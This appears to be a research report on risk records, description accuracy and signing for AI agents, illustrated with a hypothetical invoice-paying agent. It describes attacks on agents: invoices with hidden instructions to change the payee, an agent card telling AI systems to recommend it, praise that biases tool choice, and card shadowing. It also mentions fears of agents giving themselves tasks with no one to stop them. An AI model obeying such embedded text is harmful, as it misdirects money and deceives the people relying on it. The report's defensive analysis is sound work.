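The best-developed proposal for an autonomy field comes from Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*. They define autonomy as the extent to which a developer has designed an agent to operate without its user's involvement. Their five levels are named after the user's role. With invoices, the levels might look like this:

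1. Operator: the clerk pays the invoices and asks the agent for help when needed.
2. Collaborator: the clerk and the agent divide the pile, and the clerk can take over any invoice.
3. Consultant: the agent plans and carries out the payment run, asking the clerk for preferences such as which suppliers to pay first.
4. Approver: the agent does everything itself and involves the clerk only when it is stuck or needs a sign-off.
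5. Observer: the agent makes every decision. The clerk can read the log and use an emergency off-switch.

Larkfield's agent is at level 4, because it asks for approval when its confidence is below 90%.

A record has to specify which scale it uses. *Defining AI Agents* sets out another scale, in which "consultant" is the AI's role and means that the AI acts only when a person calls on it. In Feng's scale, the consultant is the human, and the agent takes the lead. An orchestrator that read only "consultant" could confuse the human's role with the agent's.

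Autonomy is also a poor measure of how much harm an agent could do. Feng and colleagues give the example of an agent that runs all day without supervision but can use only a calculator, so it has high autonomy and very little power to do harm. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a method for companies to classify their own agents, adopts the five autonomy levels and calls for stricter controls at the higher ones. That makes sense for two agents with the same tools, but an unsupervised agent with only a calculator needs less control than a supervised agent with access to a bank account.

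Feng and colleagues suggest that a third party could certify an agent's maximum level of autonomy. The certificate would apply to one combination of model, prompts, tools and environment, so the developer would have to renew it after adding a tool. To find the level, an evaluator would first run the agent with no help, then gradually increase human involvement until the agent reached a target success rate. An agent that reached that rate with no help would be at level 5.

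This test seems to mix autonomy with competence, which Feng and colleagues want to keep separate. An invoice agent that never asks for approval and gets a third of its payments wrong would miss the target on its own, so the evaluator would add help. The agent might then get a lower autonomy level than a competent agent that also never asks for approval, even though the incompetent one needs a warning more.

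A list of approval points would be more useful to a buyer than a level. Level 4 covers both an agent that asks for approval of every payment and one that asks for approval of only 16%. At 1,000 invoices a month, the first would request about 50 approvals per working day and the second about eight. Feng and colleagues worry that users who lose interest will approve requests without reading them, which seems likely at 50 a day. In Larkfield's test, 40% of the low-confidence payments were wrong, so a clerk who checked only those would have a reason to keep reading the requests.

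A tool can also have its own approval point. Chrome for Developers (2026) describes a draft of WebMCP, which lets websites offer tools to agents. The draft includes a function that lets a tool request the user's input while it runs. A bank could use something like this to require approval even if the agent's developer forgot to.

### What practitioners asked for

Elsayed and Jones provide the most direct evidence that buyers want risk fields. They interviewed ten people from companies expanding their use of agents. Besides the card fields mentioned earlier, such as evidence of least privilege, the interviewees wanted a risk assessment and a description of the agent's expected behaviour. They also wanted a map of which agents and tools each agent depends on, so they could work out how far a failure might spread.

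Interviewees were particularly worried about how to stop an agent. One asked, "Where's the kill switch in the chain?" Others feared that agents would keep giving themselves tasks with no clear owner to shut them down. They were especially worried about agents with write access, because the damage might be permanent.

The survey of 370 executives supports the fields only indirectly, because it measured demand for safeguards, audit trails and human oversight. The evidence for particular card fields comes from the ten interviews. The 40% of executives who rated human oversight of high-impact decisions as highly critical can't be compared with the 80.2% for automatic safeguards, because the 80.2% also includes people who chose plain "critical".

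Elsayed and Jones describe their method in one sentence and don't explain how they recruited participants or worded the questions. They built a prototype card for a security monitoring agent but report no test of whether it changed anyone's decision. The study is decent evidence of what worries governance staff at large companies, but weak evidence that a card with these fields would prevent harm.

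### Which fields are worth having

It is easy to think of risk fields and much harder to think of ones that people will use. Model Context Protocol's maintainers suggest five questions for any new annotation:

1. What would a client do differently because of it?
2. Does the client have to trust it for it to be useful?
3. Could a private field do the job instead?
4. Does it help with combinations of tools?
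5. Is it a hint, or does safety depend on its being true?

The first question probably eliminates the most. Jonathan Hefner, an MCP maintainer, raised it about an early draft of the comprehensive proposal, saying it wasn't clear "exactly how a client would behave differently". Here are the first two questions applied to the fields an agent record might have:

| Field | What a reader might do differently | Useful without outside evidence? |
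|---|---|---|
| Largest payment | Reject the agent, or limit the account | Yes, as an admission |
| Parts of the trifecta | Keep it apart from agents with the missing parts | "Yes" is useful; "no" isn't |
| Autonomy level | Little, if the approval points are listed | Only as a rough guide |
| Approval points | Assign someone to approve | Yes, if the deployer tries them first |
| Stop mechanism | Practise using it before connecting a bank account | Only after a trial |
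| Evidence of least privilege | Remove access the agent doesn't need | No |
| Known failures | Send those invoices to a clerk | Yes, as an admission |
| Incident contact | Report a wrong payment faster | Yes, after a test message |
| Safety test results | Choose another agent, or add checks | Weakly |

The autonomy level does worst. It might still help a company sort a thousand agents into groups for review, but an orchestrator would gain little from it.

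Evidence of least privilege requires information from both companies. Larkfield can list the access its agent needs, and the furniture maker can export the access it has granted. Ordinary software can then compare the lists and flag any access the agent doesn't need, such as access to the payroll data that came with the finance director's account.

The third question is a reason to start small. An MCP server can put experimental information in the `_meta` field, and an A2A developer can use an extension. Off-the-shelf clients won't recognise either, but a few companies could try the fields on real agents before asking for a standard.

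On the fifth question, the payment limit is the clearest example of a field whose accuracy is too important to rely on the record alone. If the furniture maker can't afford to lose more than €20,000, it should have the bank enforce that limit. The purpose of the record is to show that a limit is needed.

### The invoice agent's risk entry

Larkfield's entry for version 2.3.0, before the email tool, might look like this:

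```json
{
  "agentVersion": "2.3.0",
  "hazard": {
    "canMoveMoney": true,
    "maxPerPayment": 5000,
    "currencies": ["EUR", "GBP"],
    "maxPaymentsPerDay": "unlimited",
    "allowedPayees": "any",
    "canReversePayments": false,
    "readsPrivateData": true,
    "readsUntrustedContent": true,
    "sendsTextOutside": false
  },
  "accessNeeded": ["invoice inbox", "supplier accounts", "one bank account"],
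  "approvalPoints": ["confidence below 0.90"],
  "stop": {
    "method": "Revoke the agent's bank token",
    "whoCanUseIt": "deployer",
    "recallsSentPayments": false
  },
  "knownFailures": ["Invoices that run onto a second page"],
  "safetyTests": [
    {
      "test": "Invoices with hidden instructions to change the payee",
      "items": 100,
      "instructionsFollowed": 3,
      "testedOn": "2026-11-27",
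      "evaluator": { "name": "Larkfield", "relationship": "first_party" }
    }
  ],
  "incidentContact": "incidents@larkfield.example"
}
```

The entry has no field for overall risk. The furniture maker would keep its own record of the account's balance, the access it has granted, the clerk who approves payments, and the person responsible for the agent.

The `stop` block records that stopping the agent doesn't recall payments it has already sent. A2A lets a client cancel a task, but this doesn't reverse a completed bank transfer.

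In the safety test, following hidden instructions in three invoices out of 100 is a worse result than it sounds, because an attacker can keep trying. A 3% rate might be acceptable for ordinary errors, but if each attack had an independent 3% chance of success, someone who sent 50 such invoices would succeed at least once about 78% of the time. Even that figure may be too low, because a real attacker would reuse whatever worked.

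Some of this information would also help an attacker. *MCP-38* lists tool descriptions themselves as a threat, because they show any connected client what it could attack. A fraudster could exploit the knowledge that the agent struggles with second pages and pays without approval when its confidence is high. Larkfield could publish the hazard fields, which buyers need to choose an agent, and show the approval rules and known failures only to logged-in customers, on A2A's extended card.

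## How often developers' descriptions are wrong or manipulative

So far, Larkfield has written every entry in its record, so anyone relying on the record needs to know roughly how often developers' descriptions are wrong. Nobody seems to have checked a large set of agents against their records. The closest evidence comes from MCP tools, whose source code researchers can often read, and from the text of public agent cards.

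Roughly one tool description in eight seems to differ from the code in a way that matters, and about one agent card in eleven contains suspicious text. Clear attacks are much rarer. The studies behind these figures can show that a description is wrong, but usually not why.

### What counts as a mismatch

Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers*, give the most precise definition. They treat a tool as a description plus the code that runs. The description includes everything a model can read about the tool: its name, free text and input schema. A mismatch exists if either of these conditions holds:

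```
Φ_claim ≠ Φ_act      the described functions differ from the functions in the code
Ψ_act ⊄ Ψ_claim      the code has a side effect that the description leaves out
```

The functions a developer describes must match the actual ones exactly, but a side effect counts as a mismatch only if it happens and the description leaves it out. This seems right, because warning about a side effect that never happens rarely hurts anyone.

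Shi and colleagues divide mismatches into seven types. Here they are for an accounting tool like the one Larkfield's agent uses:

| Type | Description | What the code does |
|---|---|---|
| Undeclared function | Looks up a supplier's bank details | Also searches the company's email for them |
| Overclaimed function | Looks up bank details and confirms them with the bank | Never contacts the bank |
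| Misclaimed function | Looks up a supplier's bank details | Deletes the supplier |
| Ambiguous function | Handles suppliers | Looks up bank details |
| Undeclared resource use | Looks up a supplier's bank details | Downloads the whole accounting database each time |
| Undeclared change | Looks up a supplier's bank details | Replaces the saved details with those on the latest invoice |
| Undeclared data leak | Looks up a supplier's bank details | Also sends them to an outside analytics service |

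The undeclared change might cost the furniture maker the most. One forged invoice would divert every later payment meant for that supplier, and the tool would still return bank details as described.

### How the checker works

Shi and colleagues built a program called DCIChecker to find these mismatches. It reads a tool's source code without running it, and uses Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the judge:

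1. **Extraction:** the program finds the tool's description and the function that starts the tool. It then follows calls to the project's other functions, up to three levels deep, and lists sensitive operations such as network requests and file changes.
2. **Direct question:** the program gives the model the description and the code, and asks whether they are consistent.
3. **Reverse question:** it asks the model separately whether they are inconsistent.
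4. **Arbitration:** if both answers agree, including on the type of mismatch, the program accepts them. If not, a third prompt gives the model both lines of reasoning and asks for a final decision.

The direct and reverse questions are logically the same, but the model answered them differently. Shi and colleagues tested this on 400 real tools that human reviewers had also checked. The model found only 47% of the mismatches when asked the direct question alone. It found all of them when asked the reverse question, but about one in five of the mismatches it then reported was false. The model needed arbitration for 38% of the tools.

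With all the steps, 96% of the tools the checker flagged really had a mismatch (its precision), and it found 97% of the mismatches (its recall). On 560 artificial examples, precision was 98.5% and recall was 94%. The checker was weakest on ambiguous descriptions, where it caught 26 of 40, compared with at least 38 of 40 for every other type.

The 97% recall is too high an estimate for the full dataset because the researchers' sample of 400 contained 200 tools that the checker had flagged and 200 that it had passed. The reviewers found five mismatches among the passed tools, or 2.5%. The checker passed 15,123 tools in the full dataset, so at that rate it missed about 380 mismatches. It flagged 1,907 tools, of which about 1,830 were probably real mismatches. On these figures, its recall across the dataset was about 83%.

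### Mismatches in 19,200 tools

The dataset contains 19,200 tools from 2,214 MCP servers. Of these tools, 2,170 had no description, which left 17,030 to check. The checker flagged 1,907 tools, which is 11.2% of those with a description and 9.93% of all tools. Correcting for the checker's errors raises the 11.2% to about 13%, but the correction depends on only five missed mismatches, so anything from 12% to 16% is plausible.

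At least one tool was inconsistent on 775 servers (35%), but 183 servers, about 8% of the total, accounted for 60% of the mismatches. Servers with several mismatches tended to repeat the same type. Shi and colleagues suggest that developers may be reusing the same templates and habits.

Overclaimed functions were the most common type, at 35% of mismatches. Undeclared side effects of all three types made up 25%.

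Two of the real cases would worry anyone who pays invoices:

- One tool submits orders to a financial exchange. According to its description, the user must explicitly approve each order first, but the code submits the order immediately. An orchestrator could choose this tool because of a safeguard that doesn't exist.
- Another tool converts PDF files to text. Its developer described it as working on local files, but the code uploads each file to an outside service. If the furniture maker used it on invoices, it would be sending its suppliers' bank details to a company it had never vetted.

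The prevalence figure relies on an automated judge, although the 400 human checks make that less of a concern. The sample is a bigger limitation, because it includes only servers written in Python (nearly 40% of working servers) whose source code the researchers could read.

Many servers now run only on their owner's computers, where outsiders usually can't inspect the code. Afsar (2026), in *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains*, counted 24,135 servers in the official MCP registry in August 2026 and found that 49.7% were available only as hosted services. A company is more likely to be maintaining a hosted server, which may make its description better, but outsiders usually can't check the description against the code, which may make it worse. This study can't show which effect is larger.

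A published tool may also have no users. Afsar drew 400 installable servers at random from the registry and tried to start each one once. Of these, 48.8% started and responded properly, 13.3% needed login credentials, and most of the rest failed to start. Some of the mismatches that Shi and colleagues found are therefore probably in abandoned software. The mismatch rate per published tool could be quite different from the rate per tool call.

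### Two other counts

Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Don’t believe everything you read*, examined 10,240 MCP servers with MCPDiff, a program that measures what share of a server's functions appear in the project's documentation. The documentation covered less than 80% of the functions on 1,393 servers (13.6%), and less than 40% on 314 of those.

Shi and colleagues' similar result measures something different. Li and colleagues counted servers rather than tools, and they ignored overclaims because they were looking for hidden functions. They also checked documents that people read before installing a server, such as the README file, whereas a model chooses tools using the tool descriptions. One server for a stockbroker's service had functions for placing and cancelling orders that its documentation didn't mention, but both might still have appeared in the list of tools given to a connected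 model.

Popularity was a poor guide to accuracy. Among servers with fewer than ten stars on the code-sharing site GitHub, 13.6% fell below the 80% line. Among those with at least 1,000 stars, 26 of 105 (25%) did, possibly because popular projects have more functions than their developers want to list in a README. The most severe mismatches were rarer in this group, at 2 of 105.

Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Docs to Descriptions*, looked for a wider range of defects in 10,831 servers collected in March 2025. They counted 572 cases where a description included behaviour that didn't exist, 931 where it left out behaviour that did, and 773 where it left out side effects. Omissions outnumbered overclaims, whereas Shi and colleagues found the reverse. Shi and colleagues' later study is probably more reliable, because Wang, Li and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini to assign the labels, a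 much weaker model than Claude Sonnet 4.5. But the disagreement makes it less certain that overclaiming is the most common error.

The same study found 3,449 cases where a description gave the wrong meaning for one of a tool's inputs. Such an error could be serious in a payment tool. If the developer describes `amount` as cents but the code treats it as euros, a model paying €14 will enter 1,400, and the tool will send €1,400.

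### Manipulation in real agent cards

Agent cards are harder to check because outsiders rarely have the agent's code. Guirao Aguilera and colleagues looked only at the text. Two annotators read the 310 public cards from their crawl and labelled each one benign, suspicious or malicious, using a list of ten kinds of manipulation in three groups:

- **Influencing selection:** the developer tries to get the agent chosen for reasons other than fitness for the task. The text might give orders to the orchestrator's model, make unsupported boasts, or tell an automated reviewer to approve the card.
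- **Misrepresenting capabilities:** the card lists skills that are misleading, that have nothing to do with the agent's stated purpose, or that look harmless individually but become dangerous when combined.
- **Evading detection:** the developer hides the manipulation, for example with lookalike characters, long stretches of irrelevant text, deceptive web addresses or missing fields.

The final labels were 282 benign, 27 suspicious and one malicious. The malicious card belonged to a cryptocurrency agent. Its description was ordinary marketing copy except for a sentence telling AI systems to recommend the agent above others in its field. A rule-based check rated the card only as suspicious, because the sentence reads like advertising rather than a command.

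Even people find it hard to tell marketing from manipulation. The annotators agreed on 300 cards, including the malicious one, and disagreed on whether another ten were benign or suspicious. Those ten were nearly a third of the 32 cards that at least one annotator called suspicious.

An honest developer could easily write a description that looks manipulative. Guirao Aguilera and colleagues give an unsupported accuracy percentage as an example of manipulating an agent's ranking. If Larkfield wrote "92% accurate" in its description, an annotator could reasonably call it suspicious. The figure would be much easier to defend if Larkfield included the test conditions.

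The annotators didn't run any of the agents, so they would have labeled a plausible description of a nonexistent skill "benign". The study therefore measures how often developers' descriptions look manipulative, but not how often they are false.

### Screening cards with a model

Guirao Aguilera and colleagues also built a validator, SecCard, which an orchestrator could run before reading a card. It first checks the card's format. Fixed rules then look for warning signs such as hidden characters and superlatives, and a separate language model judges the card's meaning. This model has no tools or memory, so instructions hidden in a card can do little damage even if the model follows them.

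The researchers tried nine models as the judge on three sets of cards: the 310 real ones, 600 altered versions of benign real cards, and 260 artificial ones. The results for seven of the models were:

| Judge | Real suspicious or malicious cards caught | False alarms on real benign cards | Altered cards caught | Artificial cards caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 89.3% | 5.0% | 97.0% | 92.3% |
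| Claude Opus 4.8 | 96.4% | 25.9% | 91.0% | 81.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 100% | 28.4% | 92.3% | 86.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 100% | 45.7% | 88.0% | 81.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 82.1% | 0.7% | 68.8% | 70.8% |
| Phi-4 | 100% | 46.5% | 56.8% | 42.7% |
| Mistral Nemo | 96.4% | 14.9% | 33.7% | 25.8% |

The scoring was stricter for the altered and artificial cards, which probably explains part of the drop for Phi-4 and Mistral Nemo. If the researchers had labelled an attack in one of these cards as malicious, the judge's answer counted only if it also called the attack malicious, whereas any warning counted for the real cards.

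GPT-5.5 had the best overall results, but more than a third of its warnings on the real cards were false. It caught 25 of the 28 suspicious or malicious cards and wrongly flagged 14 benign ones. Claude Haiku 4.5 caught all 28 but wrongly flagged about 129 benign cards, so an orchestrator that rejected every card it flagged would lose almost half of the legitimate agents.

The researchers' headline result is that GPT-5.5 had 97.0% recall and a false-alarm rate of 1.7%. That rate is based on only 60 benign cards, one of which GPT-5.5 flagged. Those cards seem to have been unusually easy for several judges. Claude Opus 4.8 flagged 5% of them but 25.9% of all the benign real cards, even though the 60 were supposed to be a random sample of that full set. The difference is too large to be chance, and its cause isn't clear. In practice, such a validator would probably have a false-alarm rate closer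 to those in the table.

### How much wording sways the choice

Misleading descriptions matter more because models respond to sales language. In *Gaming Tool Preferences in Agentic LLMs*, Faghih, Wang and colleagues (2025) gave models a request and two tools that were identical except for an edit to one tool's description. They ran every pair in both orders, because models tend to favour a particular position in a list.

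When the only edit was a sentence praising the tool and urging models to use it, GPT-4.1 correctly used the edited tool in 78% of trials and the original in 11%. Combining several edits, such as claims about active maintenance and well-known users, widened the gap to 76% against 6%. The sentence also worked on the other models in a test of ten. The most susceptible was o4-mini, which was trained to reason step by step. Most of the ten models were small, and all are now old.

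In *Advertising to Agents*, Wang (2026) ran a similar test on newer models and preregistered the main hypotheses. In each trial, GPT-5.4-nano or GPT-5.4-mini chose between two tools. Adding four kinds of praise to a tool's description raised its share of the choices by 44 percentage points for nano and 43 for mini. Adding a checkable specification helped about as much as adding a single superlative.

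Praise could even lead a model to choose a tool that couldn't do the job. When a tool's numeric limit was too small for the request, nano chose it 16% of the time without praise and 51% with it. For mini, the share rose from 0% to 21%. Neither model made this mistake when the limit was a region or a language. The limit that matters most to the furniture maker is a number. Its orchestrator might choose Larkfield's agent for a €6,000 invoice, despite the 5,000 limit, if Larkfield had written the limit in a sentence next to enough praise.

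When Wang moved the limits from prose into structured fields and removed the praise, nano's share of correct choices rose from 49% to 88%. It had already been 84% for prose without praise, so most of the gain came from removing the praise. Ordinary code that compares such fields wouldn't be affected by praise at all.

Other defences were less dependable. In an exploratory test of five models, a warning in the model's instructions that some tools came from commercial partners clearly affected only Claude Sonnet 4.6. A "Sponsored" label reduced the advantage of sales-heavy listings by 26 to 34 points for four of the models but had almost no effect on DeepSeek-V3. Without these defences, Claude chose the sales-heavy listing least often, at 68% of the time, compared with 95% for DeepSeek.

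A tool's place in the list mattered too. With identical descriptions, nano and mini chose the first tool about 72 percentage points more often than the second, while Claude tended to choose the second. Praise could outweigh position, at least for nano, which chose a praised tool in second place 98% of the time and a plain tool in first place 76% of the time. For mini the two advantages were about equal, at 82% and 86%. The order in which a registry sorts its results could therefore still influence the choice, especially between tools with similar descriptions, but which position is favored would depend on the customer's model.

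Wang's preregistered results cover two small models and are provisional until independent raters check the praise phrases. Neither study covers GPT-6.2 Astra or Claude Fable 5.2, which may be less affected. But the effect has appeared in too many settings to dismiss. For example, *Under the Hood of SKILL.md* (2026) reports that agents chose skill files with manipulated descriptions over the originals 77.6% of the time.

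Developers can also gain a lot by improving their descriptions honestly. Wang and colleagues took ten groups of five real MCP servers that did the same job, and rewrote one description in each group to be accurate, complete and clear. GPT-4o-mini chose the rewritten server 72% of the time, compared with the 20% expected by chance. But a model that reads only the description can't distinguish an honest improvement from a dishonest one.

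### Drift, marketing and deceit

A description can be wrong because of honest drift, optimistic marketing or deceit. It would be drift if Larkfield released version 2.4.0 with the new email tool but forgot to change `sendsTextOutside` from false to true. It would be optimistic marketing if Larkfield wrote that its agent "handles any supplier invoice" while knowing that it struggles with second pages. It would be deceit if Larkfield deliberately removed the approval step and then advertised approval for every payment.

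Drift and neglect probably explain a large share of the errors. Wang and colleagues describe "code-first, description-last" development, in which programmers treat the description as an afterthought. The 2,170 tools with no description also look like neglect, since a blank description wouldn't help promote a tool. Shi and colleagues think some developers may not realise that the Python software for MCP takes a tool's description from a comment in the code and leaves it blank if there is no comment.

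Descriptions also rarely change. Afsar cites a study by Bharti that followed 19,099 servers for 89 days and found that only 8.6% had their descriptions rewritten. This is consistent with descriptions becoming outdated as the code changes, but doesn't prove it, because the code may not have changed either.

The high share of overclaims points to optimism among developers. Shi and colleagues suggest that many describe features they intend to build. Some may be close to finished and others may never exist, but either way the description misleads an orchestrator choosing a tool today.

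Deceit is the hardest thing to establish from these studies. Shi and colleagues found a tool that was described as a weather forecast but looked up exchange rates. This was almost certainly a copying mistake, because nobody gains from it. The missing approval step in the trading tool is more ambiguous. The developer might have planned to add the step, assumed that the client software would ask for approval, or lied. The code would be the same in all three cases, and Shi and colleagues avoid attributing intent to individual developers.

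The agent card study, by contrast, can provide good evidence of intent, because an instruction aimed at another company's model has no honest use in a product description. But its annotators couldn't detect drift, since an outdated sentence looks just like a current one. The selection experiments show only that developers have an incentive to exaggerate, not how many do.

A project's edit history could help show why its description is wrong. If the trading tool once had an approval step and a later update removed it, the description is probably out of date. If the step never existed, the description can't simply be out of date. Wang and colleagues suggest tracking descriptions over time, but even a complete history wouldn't show whether a developer who made a false claim was describing a planned feature or lying.

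Drift is also the easiest cause to fix. Shi and colleagues recommend updating descriptions whenever the code changes, and suggest that registries require evidence of a check before publishing a tool. Suppose Larkfield runs such a check on version 2.3.0 and finds that its accounting lookup saves any new bank details it sees on an invoice. It removes that behaviour in version 2.3.1 and adds this entry to its record:

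```json
{
  "descriptionCheck": {
    "agentVersion": "2.3.1",
    "method": "Tool descriptions compared with source code",
    "toolsChecked": 3,
    "mismatchesFound": 1,
    "mismatchesRemaining": 0,
    "checkedOn": "2026-12-02",
    "evaluator": { "name": "Larkfield", "relationship": "first_party" }
  }
}
```

Larkfield's earlier test results have also lapsed under its own expiry rule, because it has changed a tool and has a new version number. A developer that wants to keep its old scores therefore has a reason to avoid looking for mismatches, or to fix them without changing the version number.

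### What error rate to expect

The description of an MCP tool with public code has about a one in eight chance of being materially wrong. For a whole server, the chance that at least one description is wrong is about one in three, and probably somewhat higher given the mismatches that the checker missed. These figures are reasonable starting points for small open-source tools, but much weaker guides to a bank's hosted service.

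About 9% of public agent cards contain suspicious text. About 0.3% are clearly malicious, but that estimate rests on only one card out of 310, and the true rate could be anywhere from under 0.1% to nearly 2%. The rate could also rise quickly. Orchestrators still seem to choose unfamiliar agents only rarely, so attackers have had little to gain from writing malicious cards.

The agents that an orchestrator chooses may have less accurate descriptions than average, because exaggeration helps an agent get chosen. Suppose one description in eight is wrong, and every wrong description also contains the kind of praise that Wang tested. If two equally suitable tools would otherwise be chosen equally often, a 43-point boost means the praised one is chosen about 93% of the time. An orchestrator that repeatedly chose between two random candidates would then pick one with a wrong description about 22%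 of the time, rather than 12.5%. This is a pessimistic case, since many wrong descriptions contain no praise and many accurate ones do. But it suggests that a registry's average error rate may understate the error rate among the agents that get chosen.

There is the least evidence about performance claims, which matter most to a buyer. The code studies compare what a tool does with what its developer wrote but don't test how well it works, and the agent card study didn't test any agents. None of this research provides an error rate for claims like "46 of 50 invoices paid correctly", so the one in eight figure can't be applied to Larkfield's success rate.

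## What signatures and credentials prove

A signature on Larkfield's agent card shows who published the text and that nobody has altered it, but the text may still be false. A signed statement from an audit firm that tested the agent is better evidence, but its value depends on what the firm did, which version it tested and whether the reader trusts the firm.

### Signing an agent card

Digital signatures use a pair of keys. Larkfield signs with a private key that it keeps secret, and anyone can check the result with the matching public key. The check works on exact characters, so even an extra space would break it. The specification from A2A Protocol therefore makes developers put the card in a standard form first:

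1. Larkfield removes the `signatures` field, because a signature can't cover itself, and drops some fields that still have their default values, such as empty optional lists.
2. It sorts the field names into a fixed order and strips out unnecessary spaces.
3. It writes a short header that names the signing method and the key. The header can also give the web address of the public key.
4. It encodes the header and the card, joins them with a full stop, and signs the result with the private key.
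5. It adds the header and signature to the card and publishes the public key.

The start of Larkfield's card in standard form, and the header, might look like this:

```
{"capabilities":{"pushNotifications":true,"streaming":false},"defaultInputModes":["application/pdf"], ...

{"alg":"ES256","jku":"https://larkfield.example/keys.json","kid":"larkfield-2026-1","typ":"JOSE"}
```

The customer's software fetches the public key, puts the card it received into the same standard form, and checks the signature. The signature check protects against what Ghumare calls shadowing, in which an attacker copies a trusted card and changes only the address that receives the work. If a fraudster redirected Larkfield's invoices this way, the altered card would fail the check against Larkfield's key.

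The client still has to be sure that it is using Larkfield's key. A fraudster could sign the altered card with a different key and put that key's address in the header. A client that followed the address would find a valid signature. The client should either have Larkfield's key on file or check that the key comes from Larkfield's domain.

Checking the domain doesn't help if someone has taken over Larkfield's website. specification.website warns publishers of ARD catalogues that a key on the same site as the signed file is no evidence against tampering, because whoever can change one can change the other. According to its *Agentic Resource Discovery*, specification.website signs its own catalogue offline, so an intruder couldn't steal the private key from the publishing system. But the public key is on the same site as the catalogue, so an intruder could replace both files, and only a client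 that had saved the old key would notice.

A fraudster could also delete the signature. A2A makes signing optional and only recommends that clients check at least one signature before they trust a card. AG2's *Card Signing* explains that signing and checking are separate options that developers have to turn on in this agent programming framework. Lumar's *A2A agent card*, a guide from a software company, says unsigned cards are fine but warns publishers against signing with the sample keys printed in technical standards, since anyone can look up the private half. A careful client would remember which developers sign their cards and reject an unsigned card from any of them.

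A valid signature also doesn't show that a card is current. A2A forbids clients from using expired or revoked keys, but the card itself has no expiry date. A registry could keep serving Larkfield's card for version 2.2.0 long after Larkfield replaced it, and the signature would still be valid.

### Statements signed by other parties

An A2A card can hold several signatures, which lets a developer switch to a new key gradually. Extra signatures are a poor way to add an auditor's opinion, because each one covers the whole card. If the audit firm signed Larkfield's card, a reader couldn't tell whether the firm had tested the agent's payments or only confirmed the company's name.

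A verifiable credential suits this better. It is a standard format from the World Wide Web Consortium in which an issuer signs specific claims about a subject. The audit firm could issue one that covers only its test on forged invoices, and Larkfield could include it in the record.

NANDA's version of AgentFacts depends on these credentials. *Beyond DNS* (Raskar, Chari and colleagues, 2025) requires an authorised issuer, which could be a company, an industry consortium or a certification body, to sign each AgentFacts file. Each signed object has an expiry date, and issuers publish lists of the credentials they have withdrawn. If the audit firm learned that Larkfield had seen the forged invoices before the test, it could withdraw its credential before the expiry date.

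Raskar and colleagues aim for revocation in under a second, and propose credentials that last less than five minutes. The short lifetime doesn't achieve that aim, since a client that checked only the expiry date could accept a withdrawn credential for several minutes. To detect withdrawals sooner, the client would have to consult the issuer's list before every job, so it could no longer check credentials offline. A five-minute lifetime is also odd for an audit, because the auditing firm wouldn't repeat its test that often and its software would keep signing the same result.

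The design lets each client decide which issuers to trust. A client might accept only issuers on its own list, or require at least two independent audits. But a valid certificate can come from the company that made the agent. The paper's sample record describes a Salesforce translation agent whose certification level is "verified", and the issuer is Salesforce. A client that checked only for a valid certificate would accept Salesforce's claims about its own product.

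The other *AgentFacts* (Grogan, 2025) has different authorities sign different parts of a record. Each signature records who signed, when, which sections they checked and how confident they are. Grogan's example is an agent that prepares regulatory reports for a financial company. The agent's provider signs the record, a compliance consultancy signs for the agent's knowledge of the regulations, and a cybersecurity firm signs for its security controls. The financial company then applies its own policy, such as requiring a minimum number of signatures or a minimum confidence level.

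Splitting the work this way seems sensible, because a security firm may know nothing about payment law. The confidence levels are less useful because Grogan describes them as specific to each authority, so one firm's 90% may mean the same as another's 70%. The schema also has fields for a list of trusted validators and for the trust policy. If Larkfield fills in those fields, it is choosing its own validators, so an orchestrator should use its own list instead.

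A signature shows only that a firm vouches for a claim, so Grogan's statement that this process turns marketing claims into "independently validated facts" is too strong. Both versions of AgentFacts are mainly designs. Raskar and colleagues built a prototype for routing requests but present revocation as a design goal, not a measured result. Grogan reports no deployment.

### Domains and public logs

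An ARD identifier includes the publisher's domain, but anyone could type larkfield.example into an identifier. ARD's optional trust manifest therefore adds a cryptographic identity that the publisher can prove it controls. *ARD Trust Manifest*, a set of notes on the format, explains that verification fails unless the domain of this identity matches the domain in the identifier. ARD doesn't run this check, so the search service or the client has to.

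This publisher binding would stop a stranger from listing an agent under Larkfield's domain, but someone could still register larkfie1d.example, with the digit 1 in place of the letter l, and prove control of that. ARD is still only a proposal.

The Agent Name Service (ANS) adds a public record of registrations. A registration authority checks that a developer controls a domain, issues certificates for the agent, and enters the registration in a transparency log, which anyone can inspect and the operator can add to but can't quietly edit. If a fraudster tricked the authority into registering an agent under Larkfield's domain, Larkfield could see the entry, though this would help little if nobody there was watching the log.

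The sample agent name in Agent Name Service's (ANS) *Verifiable identity for AI agents* includes a version number, so the log could also show when each version appeared. Larkfield couldn't later pretend that version 2.3.1 existed in October. The ANS specifications are drafts under active development, but developers can already run a sample registry, a log and an offline verifier. According to the project, ANS establishes identity, and applications still decide what an agent may do.

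*A Scalable Trust Discovery Architecture for the Internet of Agents* (Zhang, Yao and colleagues, 2026) describes a prototype of a related design from China's national internet registry and Alibaba Cloud. It offers three levels of authentication. The basic level checks the agent's certificates, the next adds a transparency log, and the highest also checks that the certificate's key matches the agent's domain records. In tests, registering an agent took 58 milliseconds on average and finding one took 25. The prototype handled more than 19,000 registrations or 29,000 searches per second.

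These results suggest that a large registry could be fast enough for agents, but they don't measure how well the checks stop impostors. None of the three levels tests what an agent can do.

Standards bodies are still working out what an agent's identity should include. In February, NIST, the US standards agency, asked which metadata is essential to an agent's identity in a concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (2026). It followed up in October with Booth's *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (2026), the second post in a series on identity, authentication and authorisation. For agent records, the most useful addition to an identity would be the exact model and software version, because every test result depends on them.

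### Two drafts on capabilities and conflicting registries

*Capability Attestation Extensions for the Entity Attestation Token (EAT)* (Huang, 2025) proposes a signed token that describes an agent's capabilities. The token extends a format that hardware devices use to prove their identity and configuration. It includes a fingerprint of the model and a version number for the list of capabilities. It can also contain smaller, separately signed tokens for the agent's components, so the lab could sign for the model and Larkfield for the scaffold.

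The capabilities are labels such as `web_access` and `code_exec`, with no success rates. Third-party endorsements can be just as uninformative. In Huang's example, an outside body endorses a "capability-schema", and the draft lets that body sign either the claims or only the schema. An endorsement of the schema would show only that Larkfield had filled in the form properly. Huang's proposal was an individual internet draft with no formal standing, and it expired in December 2025.

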